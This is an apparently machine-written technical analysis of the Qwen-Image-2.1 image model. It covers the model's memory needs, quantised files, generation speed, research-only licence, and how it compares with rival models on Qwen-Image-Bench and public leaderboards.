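The model also needs working memory. At 2048×2048 pixels, the temporary vectors inside a transformer layer take about 0.9 GB if each latent position is one token. The VAE's decoder probably needs more, since its last stages work at the picture's full resolution. If it holds 128 numbers per pixel there, a single grid of them takes 1.1 GB, and the software needs more than one grid. The KV cache for reference images can add far more than this.

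Memory figures for the first Qwen-Image, a 53.97 GB download at release, provide a check on this kind of estimate. mlx-community's *Qwen-Image-Flash-8bit* lists a peak of 57.4 GB for NVIDIA's version of that model at 1024×1024 pixels. Its files total 57.7 GB, so stored parameters account for nearly all the memory. An 8-bit copy, compressed to half the size, peaks at 30.0 GB. Uncompressed, 2.1 should need about as much memory as that 8-bit copy.

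### Offloading

A card with 24 GB can run the model without holding all 31 GB at once. The encoder finishes before the first denoising step, so the software can then move it to the computer's ordinary memory and load the transformer in its place. This keeps the peak at about 17 GB. A fast connection carries about 25 GB per second, so loading 16 GB and then 14 GB takes only a little over a second per picture. The computer needs at least about 32 GB of ordinary memory to hold the parts that aren't in use.

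On smaller cards, the software can load the transformer a few layers at a time. Each layer takes about 0.44 GB, so the card has to hold very little of the transformer at once. But all 14 GB must then be copied to the card at every step, which adds up to 560 GB and 22 seconds of copying over 40 steps. Good software hides part of this delay by loading one layer while it computes another. With Turbo, the software copies only 112 GB, which takes under five seconds.

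Unsloth offers a version that it says runs on 6 GB of memory with offloading. The transformer file alone is 7.12 GB, so this version must split the transformer up.

### Quantised files

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, which makes the files smaller and the parameters less exact. INT8 uses whole numbers from −127 to 127 and a scale factor. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.5, the possible values are about 0.004 apart, and a parameter of 0.123 becomes 0.122. FP8 also uses eight bits, but stores a floating-point number, so the gaps between its possible values grow with distance from zero. In its usual form, values between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.03 apart. INT8 is therefore more exact for all but the parameters closest to zero in such a group.

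Unsloth's measurements agree with this. They include LPIPS, where a lower score means a smaller change, and SSIM, which measures how similar two pictures are in structure and is 1 for identical pictures.

| | bfloat16 | INT8 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer file | About 14 GB | 7.26 GB | 7.12 GB |
| Mean LPIPS | – | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| Worst LPIPS | – | 0.167 | 0.329 |
| Mean SSIM | – | 0.936 | 0.899 |

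INT8 changes the pictures a little over half as much as FP8 does and takes 2% more storage. Unsloth has made it the default. Both scores measure how much the pictures change, not whether they look worse. A sleeve that folds differently raises the LPIPS even if the new fold looks just as good, so the scores probably overstate the loss of quality. But a wrong letter in a caption might barely affect them, because it covers very few pixels.

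GGUF is a file format that can hold parameters at several levels of compression. Unsloth recommends the Q4_K_M level for cards with 12 to 16 GB of memory. This level stores most parameters in four bits plus shared scale factors, for an average of just under five bits per parameter, so the transformer takes up roughly 4.2 GB. A similarly compressed encoder and the VAE bring the total to about 10 GB, close to Unsloth's stated minimum of 11 GB. Unsloth measured how sensitive each layer is and kept the most sensitive ones at higher precision. Its guide gives no quality scores for the four-bit files, but they should change the pictures more than the eight-bit files do.

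For a 24 GB card, Unsloth's table pairs the INT8 and FP8 files with pictures of only 512×512 pixels, although the model can make 2K pictures. The small size would make sense if the encoder stays on the card uncompressed, because a 7.26 GB transformer, a 16 GB encoder and the VAE take up about 24 GB, which leaves little room for anything else. Offloading or compressing the encoder would free most of that memory. Unsloth labels the table's figures as estimates, not tested minimums.

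Turbo is also available in compressed form from abenzerps, whose *Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo-Quantized* includes versions in GGUF, FP8, NVFP4 (a four-bit format for recent NVIDIA cards) and MLX (a format for Apple computers).

### Can an RTX 3090 make a picture in 30 seconds?

Martindale reported that Qwen-Image-2.1 can run on hardware such as the RTX 3090, a 24 GB graphics card from 2020, and make high-quality pictures in less than 30 seconds. The card has enough memory with offloading or a compressed encoder. The time depends on the picture size, number of steps and precision.

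It is possible to work out a lower limit. The 3090 can perform at most about 71 trillion operations per second in bfloat16. At 1024×1024 pixels with one token per latent position, the transformer processes 4,096 tokens. Each needs about 8 billion multiplications per pass, and each multiplication comes with an addition:

4,096 × 8.05 billion × 2 ≈ 66 trillion operations per pass

So each pass takes at least 0.93 seconds, and 40 passes take at least 37 seconds. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, including the possibility that Qwen-Image-2.1 groups latent positions into 2×2 blocks.

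| Picture and steps | One token per latent position | One token per 2×2 block |
|---|---|---|
| 1024×1024, 40 steps | 37 s | 8 s |
| 2048×2048, 40 steps | 208 s | 37 s |
| 1024×1024, 8 steps | 7 s | 2 s |
| 2048×2048, 8 steps | 42 s | 7 s |

Real software reaches perhaps half to two thirds of the card's top speed, so actual times would be considerably longer.

At the model's full 2K resolution, the claim fails even with grouping, because 40 steps in bfloat16 take more than 30 seconds. At 1024×1024 pixels, it holds easily, but only with grouping. Turbo can't explain the reported time, because Martindale's article appeared on 23 September, more than two weeks before Turbo's release. Whoever measured the time may have used 20 steps without guidance, a smaller picture, or INT8 arithmetic, which the 3090 performs up to four times as fast as bfloat16. FP8 files wouldn't give the same speedup, because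 the card has no FP8 circuits and has to convert the numbers first.

The report is believable for a picture of about one megapixel under favourable settings, but it is not a reason to expect the standard model to produce a 2K picture in half a minute on that card.

People without a suitable graphics card can pay Qwen to run the model. TMTPost reported on 11 October that the Pro and Turbo versions were available through Qwen's online platform (*Qwen-Image-2.1Pro和Turbo API上线千问AI平台*).

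### What the licence allows

Qwen's page for Turbo lists the licence as "qwen-research", and the compressed copies of 2.1 carry the same label. Qwen introduced a licence of that name, the Qwen Research License Agreement, in September 2024 for some of its small language models. The 2024 text lets anyone use, copy, modify and redistribute the files free of charge for non-commercial purposes, which it defines as research or evaluation only. Commercial users must request a separate licence, and gen-ai.news reports the same rule for 2.1.

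The 2024 text also sets conditions for research use. Anyone who passes the files on must include the agreement, keep the copyright notice and mark any files they have changed. Anyone who uses the model or its output to train another AI model, and makes that model available, must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. The version that comes with 2.1 could differ in detail, so a company should check the copy in Qwen's repository.

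The licence defines "non-commercial" more narrowly than everyday usage does. A shop that makes its product pictures with 2.1 is using the model commercially, even if it never sells the pictures. Read strictly, the licence also excludes much of what people do with an image model at home, such as making a birthday card for their child, because it isn't research or evaluation. Qwen is unlikely to pursue a parent for that.

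The first Qwen-Image was released under Apache 2.0, which permits all of these uses. A company can build the model into a paid product or sell a modified version, as long as it keeps the notices and states what it changed. The licence also grants rights to any of the contributors' patents that the software needs. These rights are irrevocable, so the licence change for 2.1 doesn't affect the older models. A small business can still use Qwen-Image-2512 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 for free, but it needs enough memory to run a 20-billion-parameter transformer. Many of the people who would benefit from the smaller 2.1 model need permission to use it in their work.

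*Alibaba Cloud lance Qwen-Image-2.1, un modèle IA de génération d'images* reports that some observers noted the loss of the Apache 2.0 licence soon after the release. Qwen doesn't appear to have replied publicly or given a reason. The motive may have been commercial. A model this small is cheap to run, so under Apache 2.0 any hosting company could have sold it in competition with Qwen's own paid service.

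Qwen-Image-2.1 is an open-weights model, but its research-only licence does not meet the standard definition of open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, requires a licence to permit use in any field, including business. TechNode calls 2.1 "an open-source image model", which is accurate only in the loose sense that people can download the files. The first Qwen-Image has a licence that meets the standard definition, though some people would still object to calling it open source, because the initiative's 2024 definition for AI systems also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data.

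The model card, as reproduced by Unsloth, has headings for installation, use, memory and the licence, but none for content filters or watermarks. Even if Qwen had supplied a separate filter, people running the model on their own computers could remove it.

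## How its images compare with those of closed and open rivals

Qwen's claim that 2.1 beats Google's Nano Banana 2.0 is based on benchmarks the company ran itself. The headline of Martindale's article also describes the model as "competitive with OpenAI and Meta image models", but doesn't name those models. For the comparison with Nano Banana 2.0, Qwen probably used Qwen-Image-Bench, which Alibaba published in May 2026 and the Qwen team had already used to measure 2.0. Anyone can download the benchmark's prompts and judge, so outsiders could repeat the comparison.

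### How Qwen-Image-Bench scores a picture

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 prompts, half of them short and half long, each in Chinese and English. The language models Qwen3-Max and ChatGPT-5.2 drafted the prompts, then artists and designers removed the trivial or ambiguous ones and rewrote the weak ones. All the prompts ask for a new picture, so the benchmark does not measure editing.

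The judge is Q-Judger, an AI model the team made by training Qwen3.6-27B on more than 130,000 pictures scored by 80 annotators with art-school degrees. At least three annotators scored each picture, without knowing which model had made it.

Q-Judger checks a picture against up to 56 criteria, such as whether the lettering is correct or the anatomy plausible. Each criterion that applies gets a score of 0 for a clear defect, 60 for a pass or 100 for exceptional work. Software averages these into 23 ability scores, the ability scores into five category scores, and the category scores into an overall score.

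Suppose a tea-shop poster has exceptional graphic design but misspells the shop's name, so it gets one pass and one fail in text rendering. Text rendering averages 30 and design gets 100, so the creative category gets 65. If two other categories apply and both get 60, the poster scores 61.7. Correcting the name would raise that to 66.7. The misspelling therefore lowers the score by only 5 points, even though a client would reject the poster for it.

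Li and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the results for eleven of them on the Chinese prompts:

| Model | Overall | Quality | Aesthetics | Match with prompt | Real-world fidelity | Creative generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 64.69 | 58.65 | 67.53 | 65.85 | 57.38 | 75.23 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 (Google) | 59.82 | 54.77 | 61.08 | 62.40 | 54.28 | 67.05 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 59.65 | 55.14 | 60.88 | 61.72 | 53.95 | 66.35 |
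| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 59.45 | 55.67 | 60.26 | 61.25 | 54.07 | 66.23 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 57.84 | 54.39 | 58.67 | 59.28 | 51.83 | 64.94 |
| Seedream 5.0 (ByteDance) | 57.22 | 52.55 | 58.40 | 58.90 | 51.92 | 65.29 |
| FLUX 2 Max (Black Forest Labs) | 55.33 | 53.64 | 56.85 | 57.35 | 49.35 | 56.50 |
| Qwen Image 2512 | 52.06 | 51.76 | 54.74 | 52.72 | 47.00 | 50.19 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent) | 50.81 | 50.35 | 53.57 | 52.00 | 44.31 | 49.12 |
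| First Qwen Image | 49.23 | 48.44 | 52.25 | 50.72 | 43.16 | 47.30 |
| GLM Image (Z.ai) | 48.19 | 49.26 | 50.64 | 47.90 | 44.69 | 45.23 |

The paper is four months older than Qwen-Image-2.1. To beat Nano Banana 2.0 on this test, Qwen-Image-2.1 would have to score 2 points more than Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen-Image-2.0's score by 2.6 points. But a model that narrowly beat Nano Banana 2.0 would still be almost 5 points behind GPT Image 2.

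Whether 2.1 is "competitive" with OpenAI depends on the OpenAI model. GPT Image 1.5 is within 0.2 points of Nano Banana 2.0, so a model that beats one probably matches the other. GPT Image 2 is much harder to match, and OpenAI had already replaced it by 11 September, shortly before 2.1 came out. Li and colleagues did not test any Meta models.

### How far to trust the test

The judge broadly agrees with people. Senior reviewers rated pictures from all 18 models from 1 to 10, and the team compared the resulting ranking with the judge's. The Spearman correlation is 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The formula is

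ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

with n as the number of models and d as the difference between a model's two ranks. For 18 models, a correlation of 0.92 means that the squared differences add up to about 78, so a model is typically two places higher or lower in one ranking than in the other. The judge can tell GPT Image 2 from GLM Image, but it can't settle whether a model belongs in second place or fourth.

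Small gaps between scores may also be due to chance. If the scores of individual pictures had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be about 0.5 for a model's average over 1,000 prompts and about 0.7 for the gap between two models. A lead of less than 1.3 points would then be weak evidence that one model is better. Nano Banana 2.0 and GPT Image 1.5 do swap places on the English prompts.

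A bigger worry is that the developer of 2.1 also built the benchmark. More than half of the benchmark paper's 38 authors were core contributors to Qwen-Image-2.0, and the paper offers its judge as an "optimization signal" for developing image models. If Qwen tuned 2.1 on that signal, its scores would have improved more than its images. Google could not have done this with Nano Banana 2.0, which was finished before Alibaba published the benchmark.

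Qwen's own model came only fifth on Qwen-Image-Bench, which suggests that the test wasn't rigged in its favour. *Beyond Basic Generation*, Alibaba's introduction to the benchmark, also acknowledges a growing gap between scores on standard benchmarks and real-world performance. Qwen-Image-Bench is meant to narrow that gap, but only outside testers can show whether it does. Anyone with about 54 GB of graphics memory for the judge model could run the benchmark on Qwen-Image-2.1.

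Prompt rewriting could also affect the results, because half the prompts are short and a prompt enhancer helps most with those. If Qwen tested 2.1 with an enhancer, people who run the downloadable model without one will probably get somewhat worse results.

### What improved since the first Qwen-Image

The overall score rose by 5.8 points from Qwen-Image-2512 to 2.0 Pro. Creative generation improved most, by 14.8 points, followed by match with the prompt (6.6), real-world fidelity (4.8), aesthetics (3.9) and quality (2.6). Creative generation includes text rendering, comics and graphic design, where Qwen concentrated its captions and longer prompts. The 18 models also differ most in this category, with more than eleven times as much variance between them as in basic quality, where nearly all are now decent.

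Even so, 2.0 Pro is uneven within the category: its ten best points average 76.5, and its five worst average only 55.5. Li and colleagues list text accuracy, fonts, product design, comics and infographics among its weaker areas, and say the model can generate a design idea but has difficulty executing it precisely. Its text is weak mainly compared with its own strengths and with GPT Image 2, as many lower-ranked models score below 35 on text accuracy.

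Every model scores poorly on some criteria, including anatomy, where the best score is 20.9, and physical logic, where it is 31.9. Since a pass earns 60 points, even the best model on anatomy must have failed on at least 65% of the pictures judged for it.

Qwen Image 2.0 Pro is almost certainly the same model as Qwen-Image-2.0 after reinforcement learning, because all six of its scores match, to two decimal places, those that Xu and colleagues gave for that model. Reinforcement learning changes the values of a model's parameters but not their number, so Pro should be exactly as large as the base model, although its name might suggest that it has more than 7 billion parameters.

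The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* gives no parameter count for the transformer, but the news site The Decoder puts 2.0 at 7 billion. There is slight support for this in one of the technical report's prompts, which describes a courier riding down a Beijing street with "smaller model, faster speed" written in Chinese on his back.

It is still unclear from this how large the Pro version of 2.1 is, so its test results can't be assumed to apply to the downloadable version.

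### Blind votes

Arena, formerly LMArena, rates models by blind votes from visitors to its website. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* gives the standings of 22 April 2026, when Qwen-Image-2.0 ranked ninth for generating images, with 1168 points. It was the highest-ranked Chinese model and was ahead of Google's original Nano Banana, which is two models older than the Nano Banana 2.0 in Qwen's later claim. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, released that month, led with 1507 points, and the second-place model had 1271.

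The Elo formula turns these gaps into expected shares of the vote:

| Pairing | Gap in points | Expected share for the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 against Qwen-Image-2.0 | 339 | 88% |
| GPT-Image-2 against second place | 236 | 80% |
| Second place against Qwen-Image-2.0 | 103 | 64% |

GPT-Image-2 ranked far ahead of the other models. The rest of the top nine were much closer together, and Qwen-Image-2.0's expected share of votes against the runner-up was more than a third. That share is an average over all kinds of visitor requests, and it was probably higher for long Chinese text.

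By the first week of August, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro was in sixth place, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the Arena rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In the last week of November, IT之家 reported, Seedream 5.5 entered in eleventh place with 1296 points. It was the highest-ranked Chinese model, so ten models from outside China ranked above every Alibaba model on the list. Qwen-Image-2.1 may not have been listed yet, because Arena adds a new model only after it has collected enough votes.

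Ten weeks after the release, no Qwen model was near the top of the board, where one should have been if ordinary users rated 2.1 as highly as the leading models. That makes it hard to believe that a small open model has caught up with the best closed ones. Qwen's narrower claim could still be true, because it concerns one Google model that had been out for months.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a similar vote. 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026) reported in June that HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, from the Chinese company HiDream.ai, was second only to OpenAI there, with 1265 points from more than 4,000 comparisons. 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT Images 2.5 took the top two places in September. Points from the two sites can't be compared because each site's scale depends on its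 own voters and models.

A third leaderboard, Alibaba's AI Arena, has a confusingly similar name. Qwen-Image-2512 came fourth overall and first among open models in more than 10,000 blind tests there, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's new open Qwen image model aims for more natural looking results*. A few months later, the same model came twelfth of 18 on Qwen-Image-Bench, but it faced different competitors, so the two ranks aren't directly comparable.

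### Editing and hands-on tests

Neither Qwen-Image-Bench nor the generation leaderboards cover editing. Arena ranks editing separately, but there seems to be no published editing rating for 2.1. *HiUni* still provides the best independent evidence on 2.1's editing, and its scores place the model slightly behind Qwen's own Qwen-Image-Edit-2511.

*Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports a September test in which thirteen people who produce images for a living compared the leading models. The test included Qwen-Image-2.0 but not 2.1. The testers found that no model was best for every job. GPT Image 2 was best for precise commercial work, though slower. Qwen-Image-2.0 stood out for controlled editing, Nano Banana 2 for fast rounds of changes, and FLUX.2 Klein for trying out ideas quickly.

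The result fits the design of 2.0, which the Qwen team trained on editing from an early stage. But the panel had only thirteen people, and the publisher, Everypixel, sells its own image tools. Rebules also notes that weak models are easy to rank because they garble text or draw four objects instead of five. Once such errors become rare, people disagree about which picture is better, and a single score hides much of that disagreement. This applies to every ranking here.

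### The developer's own examples

The 2.0 report also shows pictures from several models side by side. One prompt was for an ink painting that includes the whole *Preface to the Orchid Pavilion*, a classical Chinese text of more than 300 characters. According to the Qwen team, GPT-Image-2 wrote the characters too small and made many mistakes, Nano Banana Pro repeated passages, and Wan2.7 Pro, another Alibaba model, wrote something unrelated. The team says Qwen-Image-2.0 reproduced the text with "negligible errors".

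The second text prompt is the Beijing street with the courier. Its shop signs, posters and a snowman's blackboard carry more than a dozen pieces of writing, many advertising Qwen-Image-2.0. According to the team, GPT-Image-2 got the main signs right but filled the smaller ones with gibberish. Wan2.7 Pro put the courier's slogan in a corner of the picture, like a subtitle, instead of on his back.

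The team tested editing by asking models to add a poem to a landscape. Another test was to put a carrot, a tissue and a hat from another picture on or near a cat without changing the cat. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 altered the cat's fur, Wan2.7 Pro changed its pose, and Seedream 5.0 Lite placed the carrot and the tissue behind it. The team also asked for a scene of a painter painting the person in the source photograph. Nano Banana Pro changed the person's face and posture, while Qwen-Image-2.0 kept the face, the sunglasses and the pattern of the cardigan.

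Many of these faults are objective errors, such as a poem written out twice. Others are matters of taste, such as characters that are "excessively small" or a carrot with "insufficient realism", and the developer made those judgments while comparing its own model with competitors.

The selection of examples is a larger problem. The report discusses eight comparisons in detail, and Qwen-Image-2.0 wins them all. In three of them, the report names faults in GPT-Image-2's pictures. With the 12% share of votes that the Arena ratings imply, the chance of beating GPT-Image-2 in three randomly chosen comparisons is about 1 in 500. The odds are better on long Chinese text, but the eight wins are still better evidence of how the team picked the examples than of how often the model wins. A model that wins only 12% of votes still produces enough winning pictures to fill a few figures.

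The team's choice of rivals also favors Qwen-Image-2.1. GPT-Image-2 is missing from the editing comparisons, and ByteDance's model is represented by its Lite version. On Qwen's own benchmark, which uses 1,000 prompts instead of eight, GPT-Image-2 is ahead in all five categories and scores more than 84 points for text layout.

The examples show that 2.0 can write several hundred characters of text in one picture and carry a face into a new scene, but not how often it succeeds. They also can't show whether 2.1 does better, because 2.0 made all of them.

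### How large the rivals are

gen-ai.news summed up the claim for 2.1 as performance "competitive with larger closed models". The word "larger" is an inference. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't appear to have published parameter counts for their current image models. They may well be larger, because a company that runs its models in its own data centres has less need to fit them onto a home graphics card.

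24/7 Wall St. reported that GPT Images 2.5 takes less than half as long as GPT Image 2 at the same price. A smaller network could explain that, but so could fewer steps, faster chips or better software.

Open models can be compared properly because their developers publish their sizes. The last column repeats the scores on Chinese prompts, and a dash means Li and colleagues didn't test the model.

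| Model | Part that makes the picture | Separate encoder | Qwen-Image-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 7B | 8B | – |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 (tested as Pro) | 7B, by press reports | 8B | 57.84 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 20B | 7B | 52.06 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 80B, about 13B active per token | None | 50.81 |
| GLM-Image | 16B, in two stages | None of comparable size | 48.19 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 32B | 24B | – |
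| Z-Image | 6B | 4B | – |
| LongCat-Image | 6B | 7B | – |

HunyuanImage-3.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. It uses about twice as much computation per token as a 7-billion-parameter transformer, but it needs about 160 GB to store all 80 billion parameters in bfloat16.

Among the models with a score, size doesn't predict quality. The smallest scores highest and the largest is in the middle. Age explains part of this, since HunyuanImage-3.0 and the first Qwen-Image date from 2025. Age doesn't explain all of it, because GLM-Image is last and came out only about a month before Qwen-Image-2.0. Training data, captions and reinforcement learning evidently matter more than parameter count at these sizes. Without reinforcement learning, Qwen-Image-2.0 would have scored 55.23 and dropped from fifth place to ninth.

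The most interesting model missing from the comparison is FLUX.2-dev, whose transformer is more than four times as large as the one in 2.1. Black Forest Labs also sells stronger versions, Pro and Max, whose sizes it hasn't disclosed. They scored 54.57 and 55.33 respectively, both below Qwen Image 2.0 Pro. FLUX.2-dev, the downloadable version, would probably have scored lower still, so 2.1 is likely to beat it on this benchmark if 2.1 is at least as good as its predecessor.

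Z-Image is the closest match to 2.1, with a single-stream transformer of nearly the same size and an encoder half as large. The evidence for Qwen's advantage over Z-Image is indirect. Qwen-Image-2512 was ahead of Z-Image on AI Arena, and 2.0 Pro is well ahead of 2512 on Qwen-Image-Bench. Alibaba owns both tests, but it also owns Z-Image, so favouritism is a less likely explanation. Z-Image's licence permits commercial use, which is an advantage for businesses.

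The strongest open competitor may be HiDream.ai's HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604, which ranked first among open models on the Artificial Analysis board in late May, according to 快科技. Unlike Qwen's models, the HiDream-O1 models have no separate text encoder or VAE. A single transformer processes pixels and words as tokens in one shared space, so small letters don't have to survive compression. However, the transformer has to learn what Qwen's models get ready-made from Qwen3-VL and the VAE. A blind vote between HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 and Qwen-Image-2.1 would be a more informative test of Qwen's three-part design than another comparison with Nano Banana.
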